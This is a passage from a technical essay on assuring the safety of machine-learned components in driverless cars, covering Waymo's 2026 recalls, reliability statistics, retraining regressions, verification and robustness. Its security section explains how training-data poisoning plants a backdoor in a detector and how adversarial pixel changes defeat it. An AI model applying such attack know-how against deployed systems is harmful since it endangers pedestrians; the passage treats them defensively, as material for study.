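Detector A misses one person in five, while Detector B misses nobody but brakes unnecessarily in about 2 percent of the empty scenes. A program that always answered "nobody" would be 90 percent accurate on these images. Jacobs (2018), in the master's thesis *Safety through Machine Learning Applications*, also found in a simulation that algorithms that scored equally well could strike different balances between misses and false alarms.

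Even separate rates for misses and false alarms don't reflect how dangerous the errors are. Missing a person 60 metres away on the pavement counts as much as missing one 15 metres ahead in the lane. Sixteen misses spread over a day count as much as sixteen in a row, which leave the example car too little room to stop.

### Availability when there is always an answer

For a machine that is either working or broken, engineers calculate availability as the average time to a failure divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time. If the detector's computer crashes once in 1,000 hours and takes six minutes to restart, its availability is 1,000 / 1,000.1, or 99.99 percent.

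If the camera faces the low sun for six minutes in a ten-hour day, the network still returns ten lists a second, but all of them are empty whether or not somebody is ahead. Availability means readiness for *correct* service, so the detector is unavailable for those six minutes, or 1 percent of the day. Glare causes a hundred times as much unavailability as the crashes do, and none of it appears in a log of when the software was running.

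If a self-driving car can recognise glare, it can pull over until the sun has moved. The passengers lose six minutes, but the car no longer endangers pedestrians it cannot detect. Stopping makes the car less available, and it improves safety only as long as the stop itself is harmless.

Suppose the first fleet drives 10 million kilometres a year and its engineers consider lowering the detector's threshold so that the cars brake for fainter signs of a person. The cars would make fewer late detections but more needless stops, and one needless stop in 10,000 injures someone because the driver behind hits the car.

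| Threshold | Late detections | Needless stops | Injuries from late detections | Injuries from needless stops | Total injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 20,000 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 200,000 | 1.25 | 20 | 21.25 |

Lowering the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 makes the fleet somewhat safer but less available. Lowering it further to 0.2 makes the fleet both less safe and less available, even though the detector misses fewer people.

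The best setting depends on the road. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and about 105 metres from 105 km/h. A car that stops in a freeway lane at night is therefore a serious hazard, while the same car stopped at a city kerb is hardly one. Stopping on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance is also dangerous, so a car that treats stopping as always safe will sometimes choose the worst option.

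### Waymo's record in 2026

In November 2026, Waymo lost access to every freeway in California, although it could cite a large safety advantage over human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it treated as comparable. Still, the mileage is large, and injuries on the road are far better evidence about safety than any detector's accuracy. The figure is an average over many kinds of road and software versions, so it gives little information about a rare situation.

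Closed freeway lanes were such a situation. Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It reported no broken part and said that all 3,871 recalled systems had the defect. In the terms of ISO 21448, these shortcomings were functional insufficiencies.

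Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The return was slow, and in late July Holt (2026) still reported it as just beginning, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Incidents involving closed lanes then resumed, with eleven more between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

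On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo had now halted freeway rides in the state twice in one year, Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It stopped them everywhere but kept its cars running on city streets.

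Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would add nothing to a count of injury crashes. The department was concerned about the workers and equipment in those lanes. A car that drives into a closed lane at speed has already departed from correct service, and whether anybody is standing there is a matter of luck. Waymo's comparison is compatible with California's bar because the comparison measures average harm, while the bar addresses the risk in a particular situation. Judging the size of that risk would also require the number of closures the cars handled correctly, which the published incident counts do not include.

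Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says one covers closed freeway lanes and the other covers intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. The car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November. It still had no final remedy for the closed lanes on 30 November, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, which avoids the hazard only by reducing availability.

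Waymo had made the same trade in the spring. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car had already detected the danger, so a better detector would not have helped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo responded the same day by excluding times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This limited the conditions in which the cars could operate while Waymo developed a permanent fix.

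Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a rule against obstructing traffic can be dangerous. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then moved off too early. A feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles moved the cars when the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus or another such vehicle. The feature was already in use, but it began to cause this behaviour only after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The behaviour came from the combination of the old feature and the new predictor, so either could be called the fault.

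Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

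In both the school-bus and the freeway cases, engineers identified a cause and changed the software, but the same kind of failure recurred. This would be expected if several triggering conditions can lead to the same behaviour and a repair addresses only some of them. California's bar will remain in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The first incident in the latest freeway recall occurred fourteen weeks after the cars started returning to freeways in June, so a few months without incidents after the next update would be weak evidence that it had fixed the problem.

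## Reliability: what testing can show and what retraining undoes

The more rarely a system is allowed to fail, the longer the failure-free record needed to show that it is reliable enough. For a system that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's shutdown system, engineers state the target as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails on a given call. For a system that works continuously, they use a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour.

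The example car can have both a probability of failure on demand and a failure rate. A demand occurs when somebody is in the car's path, and the car fails if it brakes too late. If it fails on one demand in 10,000 and meets one demand every ten hours, its failure rate is 10⁻⁴ / 10 = 10⁻⁵ per hour. (These figures, like all those for the example car, are invented.) Both measures depend on the operational profile, which is how often different situations arise in real use. A car that meets most of its pedestrians at night may fail more often than an identical car used by day.

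### Whether software can have a failure rate

Some safety engineers reject such figures for software. Khlaaf argues that hardware safety techniques rest on random failures, such as those that radiation causes in a component, whose frequency engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause and will recur until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and would not uncover design flaws, and extends the argument to machine-learning models.

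Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, make the objection more concrete. They attack the Bernoulli process, a model in which every trial has the same probability of failure and no outcome affects another. One of their imaginary programs cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. Another has a counter that overflows after 65,535 successful runs, so the next run is certain to fail. Standards differ too. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts statistical testing of software, while DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, does not accept failure rates inferred from how rigorously the software was developed.

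The usual reply is that chance enters through the operational profile. As a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list explained in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever they recur exactly, but nobody knows when they will. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure, and that the timing of failures is still uncertain. A detector that misses people with umbrellas and no one else behaves deterministically, but if 2 percent of the people it encounters carry one, it has a 2 percent chance of missing the next person.

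Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that Daniels and Tudor's examples do not meet the conditions for using the model. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook mistake, because the testers failed to sample the dates on which the program would run. They add that methods for software with a memory of earlier runs have existed since the 1990s.

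I think the reply refutes the claim that software cannot have a failure probability. But part of the objection still holds, and it matters more for learned components. Testers can easily sample dates properly once they know that the date matters. Nobody has a complete list of what matters to a pedestrian detector, so even careful testers can make the equivalent of the leap-year mistake. A failure probability also depends on both the software and its profile, and it does not tell developers what to repair.

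### What failure-free testing shows

Suppose that a system has run for n hours without failing, and that nobody knows anything else about it. If its failure rate is λ, the chance of n clean hours is e^(−λn). One way to express ignorance is to treat every rate as equally likely beforehand. The chance of m more clean hours is then

∫ e^(−λ(n+m)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λn) dλ = n / (n + m),

where both integrals run over all rates from zero upwards. When m = n, the result is 1/2. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use this rule to show why aircraft makers cannot rely on testing alone: even odds of a billion clean hours would take a billion clean hours of testing.

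A safety claim usually needs better than even odds. Testers can instead ask how likely a system that only just misses its target would be to pass the test. If it fails with probability p on each demand, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to be at most 5 percent, n must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The same rule works for hours and failure rates.

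| Target | Clean testing for even odds of 1/p more | Clean testing for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1 billion hours (114,000 years) | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |

The 95 percent figures are three times as large because showing that the underlying failure rate is below p takes more evidence than giving even odds on whether a failure will happen in a coming period. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, 1/p failure-free hours would give only 63 percent confidence that the rate is below p. After 3/p failure-free hours, that confidence would reach 95 percent, and the chance of another 1/p hours without failure would be three in four.

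Whether testing is practical depends on which of the two targets a system must meet. A laboratory that simulates one demand a minute can run 30,000 in three weeks. The main protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of no more than 10⁻³ per demand, since other protection stood behind it. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 342 years, even with a thousand copies running day and night.

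Driverless cars are closer to the second case. American drivers have about one fatal crash in 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that it would take 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse.

If one test fails and the developers don't change the system, the number of demands required rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or 47,000 for the 10⁻⁴ target. If they repair the fault, they have a new system. As Daniels and Tudor note, 10,000 hours with ten failures, all since repaired, are much weaker evidence than 10,000 hours without a failure.

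### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Aircraft software enters service without 342,000 years of testing because engineers also have evidence from its design and verification. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results. It starts from a prior, a probability assigned before the tests, and updates it with the results. A full prior would give a probability to every possible failure rate, and few experts have had the feedback needed to judge these probabilities well.

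Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, developed, an assessor supplies only P, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause the failures in question. Let q be its probability of failure on demand if it does have such a fault. After t clean tests, the chance of kt more is

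R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(t + kt)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^t].

The assessor does not know q, so the method uses whichever value makes R smallest. If q were large, the system would almost certainly have failed already. If q were tiny, it would probably survive the future tests as well. The worst value lies in between. With P = 0.95 and k = 10, it gives a faulty system a 78 percent chance of passing the first t tests and only a 9 percent chance of passing the next 10t, so

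R ≈ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78 × 0.09) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78) ≈ 0.964.

An assessor who is 95 percent sure that a system is fault-free can therefore be at least 96 percent sure of ten times as much clean operation as the tests covered. The formula gives these minimum values for other priors:

| Prior confidence that the system is fault-free | Chance of as much clean operation again | Chance of ten times as much |
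|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% |

With all failure rates equally likely and no belief in fault-freeness, the corresponding chances would be 50 and 9 percent.

Most of the 96 percent comes from the prior. A fault-free system never fails, so before the first test, the chance of any amount of clean operation was already at least 95 percent. Strigini says more generally in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same mailing list, that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

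Choosing a pessimistic value of q by intuition can make the conclusion too optimistic. For example, if a faulty system is assumed to fail every time, passing a single test would prove the system fault-free. The method therefore searches for the worst value of q given the tests the system has passed.

The tenfold multiplier allows a gradual rollout, which engineers call bootstrapping. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a type of system must run for 10⁹ hours over its lifetime, but the few copies in use in the first year will run for only 10⁵. With the 95 percent prior, 10⁴ hours of clean testing support that first year, and a clean first year then supports a longer second period. Bishop and colleagues worked out how fleet growth affects this. With k = 10 and a constant number of cars, one clean year supports ten more. If new cars join at a constant rate, one clean year supports only √11 −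 1, or about 2.3 more years, because the larger fleet accumulates hours faster.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies on tests and accumulated experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts bootstrapping when justified prior confidence supports it. They concede his point that early users bear more risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the early risk is itself tolerable.

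### Whether a neural network can earn such a prior

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence that software is fault-free comes from understanding how it works and showing that it behaves properly in all circumstances, and that nobody understands a large neural network this way. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they write that the remaining methods, such as random testing and attempts to provoke errors, "deliver very low confidence".

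For the pedestrian detector, the prior depends on what counts as a failure. If every missed person in an image counts, the detector has known failures, so P is zero. If only late braking counts, P can be above zero, but an assessor would still need grounds for believing that no possible scene leads to late braking. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence of this kind in a car for open roads.

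The best opposing case is that an assessor can have prior confidence in a system without assuming that its network is perfect. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes drawing this confidence from verified aspects of the learned component's behaviour, and from simple safety subsystems that can stop a car, possibly without any machine learning. The assessor also only needs confidence that the system is very unlikely to fail, rather than fault-free. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation in which an assessor is 90 percent sure that a car is a hundred times safer than a target of one fatality in 100 million miles. This reduces the fatality-free distance needed for 95 percent confidence in the target from 275 million miles to 69 million.

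This weaker prior is useful for limited trials. Bishop and colleagues consider a decision maker who is 80 percent sure, from simulations, track tests and similar systems, that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. Early in testing, this belief supports driving three times as far as the cars have already driven, with 90 percent confidence that no accident will happen.

For a whole fleet, the opposing argument mostly replaces the problem of testing with the problem of justifying prior confidence. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that a car is a hundred times better than required needs a reason beforehand, which 69 million miles of driving cannot provide. Prior confidence in conventional software has also been badly misplaced. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first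 Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket. A modest prior about a learned component can be reasonable, but the 95 percent prior behind the tenfold multiplier has no comparable basis.

### What the arithmetic assumes

All these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample from the operational profile. For a reactor's protection system, engineers can describe the possible demands with a few quantities such as pressure and temperature. Street scenes can't be described so briefly, and driving around a city for a month samples only that month's weather and that city's pedestrians.

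Counting images instead of encounters makes the sample look far larger than it is. At ten images a second, a car collects 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but many of them show the same people in the same light. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when an assessor doubts that successive results are independent, worst-case confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, then falls towards zero. A very long clean run can come from a long stretch of easy conditions, and in the worst case that becomes a better explanation than a reliable system.

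Testers also need some way to judge each result correctly. For a detector, the judge is usually a person, who may also overlook somebody in the dark. Judging the whole car is harder. Salako and Muhammad point out that if the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using a model that could be wrong.

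A record of failures must also distinguish misses from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad compared calculations with and without this distinction. When they counted both as simply failures, failure-free operation after one failure could restore 95 percent confidence. When they separated the two and allowed for the possibility that the classifier could never make one kind of mistake, no amount of failure-free operation was enough. When they assumed a small minimum probability for each kind, confidence could be restored, but this could take about a thousand times as many failure-free results.

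Finally, future conditions have to resemble past ones. Streets change with the seasons, new vehicles appear, and pedestrians may learn that driverless cars stop for them and step out more boldly. A detector trained on older images may not be prepared for these changes.

### What retraining does to the evidence

Maintainability may be a strength of learned components, because developers can collect images of people under umbrellas, retrain the detector and send the new version to every car overnight. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect. But retraining can change the detector's response to any image, including images the old version handled correctly.

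Researchers call such a loss a negative flip: the old model was right and the new one is wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as

NFR = Pr(new model wrong | old model right).

Suppose the old detector finds 9,800 of 10,000 recorded pedestrians and the retrained one finds 9,850. The new version may detect 150 people the old one missed but miss 100 the old one found, for a negative flip rate of 100 / 9,800, or about 1 percent. If most of those 100 are wheelchair users, the update has raised the average detection rate but made the car more dangerous for them. The same paper found no signal that reliably predicts which correct answers a language model will get wrong after an update.

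Some training methods try to reduce negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) links these flips to small margins, where the correct label only narrowly beat the alternatives and a slight shift can reverse the result. Flips are most likely when developers add new categories, for example to separate scooter riders from pedestrians.

A more direct approach is to repair a few weights and leave the rest alone. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried this at Fujitsu on a network that sorted images of cars into seven classes. Their software looked for weights that strongly affected the network's output on misclassified images but not on correctly classified ones. It then searched for new values for those weights, rewarding each corrected error and penalising each new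 one. They ran each of 66 combinations of settings ten times.

For partly hidden cars, the repair did not lower overall accuracy, but it made the network misclassify some images it had previously classified correctly. For images of the fronts and backs of cars, the best settings avoided this but improved accuracy only slightly. When the team required no new errors on either the training or the test images, the software corrected very few misclassifications, sometimes one or none. The researchers warn that success on known images cannot guarantee that the repair will cause no new errors on unknown ones.

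On the strictest view, statistical evidence from one version of a system does not carry over to the next. Daniels and Tudor hold that a reliability claim is valid only for the version tested, on the same hardware. Salako and Muhammad likewise limit their results to the period between significant updates, which include further training and changes to the decision threshold. By this standard, a fleet's total mileage, such as Waymo's 270 million driverless miles, does not automatically count as a test of its latest software.

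Discarding the old version's operating record seems wasteful if there is good reason to think that the new version is at least as safe. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, asked when that record can help. Their answer depends on exactly what the assessor believes about the two versions. If the assessor believes only that systems of the new type are usually no worse than those of the old type, then beyond a certain point, more failure-free operation of the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. This is because the record is evidence that the old version was exceptionally good, which in the worst case makes it more likely that the new one is worse.

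The problem disappears if the assessor is confident, with probability φ, that the new version is no worse however good the old one was. With an unlimited clean record for the old version and n clean tests of the new one, the confidence that the new version meets a bound p is at least

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where ε is a stricter bound that the assessor already had some confidence both versions would meet. Before any new tests, this equals φ. With φ = 0.9, p = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁵ (invented values), about 8,300 clean demands bring it to 95 percent, compared with 30,000 without the old record.

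Adding an independent safety monitor can justify the belief that the new system is no worse than the old one, because the new system then fails only where the old one also failed. Retraining gives no such assurance, because the new version can fail where the old one succeeded (a negative flip). The better the old detector was, the harder it is to be sure that its replacement is no worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a newer method for handling a change of surroundings. In its example, an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving, with 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

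Other evidence may be more likely to stay valid after an update. If a retrained detector still outputs the same kind of boxes at the same speed, developers need not re-examine the brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update which keeps a component's contract with neighbouring components may need only local checks, while one that changes the boundary between components can invalidate several later claims. There are no general rules yet for telling these cases apart. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends analysing the impact of every safety-relevant change, retesting the affected behaviour, and never releasing an update only because its average score improved.

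Recorded scenes are the easiest evidence to reuse. Developers can run the old images through the new detector, compare the results person by person, and look for groups that it misses more often than the old one did. But if they keep retraining until every recorded scene passes, those scenes are no longer a random sample of what the car will encounter. A new claim that the probability of failure is 10⁻⁴ per demand would need 30,000 failure-free demands that played no part in choosing the new version.

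## Security and robustness of learned components

A run of 30,000 failure-free demands supports a claim of 10⁻⁴ only if the demands arrive as they ordinarily do on the road, not if an attacker chooses them. Suppose the example car fails on one demand in 10,000. Someone who works out what that demand looks like can stage it at will, and the next pedestrian involved then faces a failure probability close to 1. Every car in the fleet runs the same weights, so a trick that works on one car probably works on all of them. Failure-free mileage is evidence of how rarely ordinary streets produce a failing input, but it is almost no evidence of how hard such an input is to find. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an attacker needs only one working input, while a defender ideally has to stop them all.

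### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Confidentiality covers both the training images and the weights, and every deployed car carries a copy of the weights. An outsider who can query a network often enough can train an imitation on its answers, and some networks reveal details of individual training examples. Losing the weights is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the usual searches for inputs that fool a network rely on the same gradient calculations that developers use in training. Anybody who has the weights, or a good imitation of the network, can run those calculations in private.

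The integrity of a learned component is harder to check than that of ordinary software. An attacker who slips images into a detector's training set can plant a backdoor, so that the detector works normally until a chosen pattern comes into view. Comparing the installed weights with the released ones would reveal a flipped bit but not the backdoor, because the released weights already contain it. An attacker can also leave the system alone and change what the camera sees, for example with a printed pattern on a jacket. Researchers call an input altered to cause a wrong answer an adversarial example. The system then fails even though its integrity is intact in the strict sense, since nobody has improperly altered the system itself.

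Attacks on availability can exploit the time a component takes to respond. Some detectors take longer when an image produces many candidate boxes, and some networks do more computation on inputs that seem difficult. An attacker can arrange a scene to trigger this extra work so that a correct answer arrives too late, which is a timing failure. A cruder attack, such as placing a life-size cardboard figure at the kerb, requires no knowledge of the software and may stop every car that passes.

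### Natural and hostile disturbance

Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which originate outside the system. Whether a fault is external depends on where engineers draw the system's boundary. For example, a worn camera sensor is an internal fault if the system is the whole car, but an external fault if the system is only the detector that uses the camera's images. Mohseni and colleagues note that engineering guidelines treat natural disturbances as safety hazards and hostile ones as security hazards, while machine-learning papers often use "safety" to mean resistance to attackers.

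A little arithmetic shows how different the two kinds of disturbance can be. Let a much simplified detector compute its score as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1 and a weight of either +0.0016 or −0.0016 (invented figures). Somebody may change each pixel by at most ε = 8/255, or about 3 percent of the full range. An attacker who knows the weights darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others, so that every change lowers the score. The total drop is

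ε × Σ|wᵢ| = 0.031 × 16 ≈ 0.5,

which takes a pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.4, below the detection threshold. If sensor noise changes each pixel by the same amount but in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is

ε × √(Σwᵢ²) = 0.031 × 0.16 ≈ 0.005.

The hostile change is a hundred times as effective as the natural one, although it changes no pixel by more. The ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the image. Many real detectors respond to small changes in an image almost as a weighted sum would.

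Success against noise is very weak evidence of resistance to attack. Training on images of rain helps a detector handle rain, but an attacker can use a different disturbance. Conversely, a detector that withstands every change of up to 3 percent also withstands random noise of that size, but it may still fail under glare, which can turn thousands of pixels white. Cullen and colleagues make the same point about rotating or shifting an image. Robustness to one set of disturbances carries over to another only where the two overlap, so developers have to test each separately.

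Defending a network against attacks can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks that developers trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. A network trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 classified 83.5 percent of unaltered images correctly. The same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels classified 57.2 percent correctly. A similar loss of accuracy in a pedestrian detector would make it more dangerous whenever it was not under attack.

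### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f_θ the network and δ the change to the image. The inner problem is to find the δ within the limit ε that raises the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, the training software alternates between them. For each batch of images, it takes several small steps that change the images to raise the loss, cutting back any change that exceeds ε, and then one step that changes the weights to lower the loss. With ten inner steps, each update of the weights needs about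 eleven times the usual computation.

The weakness is in the inner maximum. The software finds a bad δ but can rarely confirm that it is the worst, so the loss it minimises is only a lower bound on the true worst case, and an attacker with a better search may still succeed. According to Cullen and colleagues, adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, researchers then developed multi-step attacks, and a further defence against those also failed. To end this cycle, developers need an upper bound on the harm that any change within the limit could do.

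### Proving a property over a region of inputs

Formal verification is meant to provide such a bound. A verifier takes a fixed network, a region of inputs and a required property of the output, and searches for either a proof that the property holds throughout the region or an input that violates it.

Neural networks are hard to verify because of their nonlinear steps. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. If a verifier knew which case applied to every ReLU, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast on every network.

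Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up each answer in a huge table, and engineers had compressed a prototype of that table about a thousandfold into 45 small networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so a naive search might have to check up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Reluplex begins by letting ReLUs violate their rule, then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repair does not resolve the violation. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for instance, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had been able to verify networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

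Today's best verification tools mostly combine quickly computed bounds with splitting into cases. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 might output max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with the requirement that the output never exceed 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the requirement. The verifier then splits the input region at x = 0. On either half, one term is always 0, so the sum is at most 1 and the requirement holds.

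In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. ACAS Xu problems that once took up to several days, or never finished, now get less than two minutes each, and three tools solved all of them. The winner's results on five sets of problems show how much depends on the network and the region:

| Network | Inputs covered | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
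|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | Small changes to a 52 × 52 image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object classifier | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | Changes of one brightness level | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Small changes to every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The object detector is the most similar to the example car's. The property to be proved is that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence, which is roughly what a planner needs. But its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, and an image from a one-megapixel camera has about 370 times as many pixels as the detector's input. Size is not the only obstacle. The winner also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some allowed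 only a single pixel to change. For the traffic signs it proved nothing, and in 36 of 45 cases found a small change that altered the answer.

Verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported verdicts from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI system write it over two months. Some errors may go undetected. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. Under the rules, a proof counts unless another tool produces a counterexample, and the problem-setters had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, so ACT's score could reflect either a better method or an error.

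A correct proof about a network may also fail to cover what its users care about. The property "If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, command a turn" concerns a single output, but avoiding a collision takes a series of turns, each of which changes the next input. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft responded instantly to every command and the intruder flew straight. Working backwards from near-collisions, they found safe starting points that led to them. The prototype could steer an aircraft into a collision even under these ideal conditions, five years after the first proofs about its outputs. This kind of analysis now has its own annual competition, which Sasaki describes as complementary to the one for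 networks alone.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works with almost any design. The developers wrap the network in a new classifier that makes many copies of the image, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between clouds of noisy images. Suppose the network gives the top answer with probability p when the cloud is centred on the original image. If an attacker moves the image by a distance ‖δ‖, the cloud moves with it, but for a small move the old and new clouds are nearly the same. Even for the least favourable network possible, the probability of the top answer cannot fall below

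Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The top answer stays in the majority as long as this exceeds one half, that is, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). If there are more than two classes and the runner-up has a probability of at most q, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) ).

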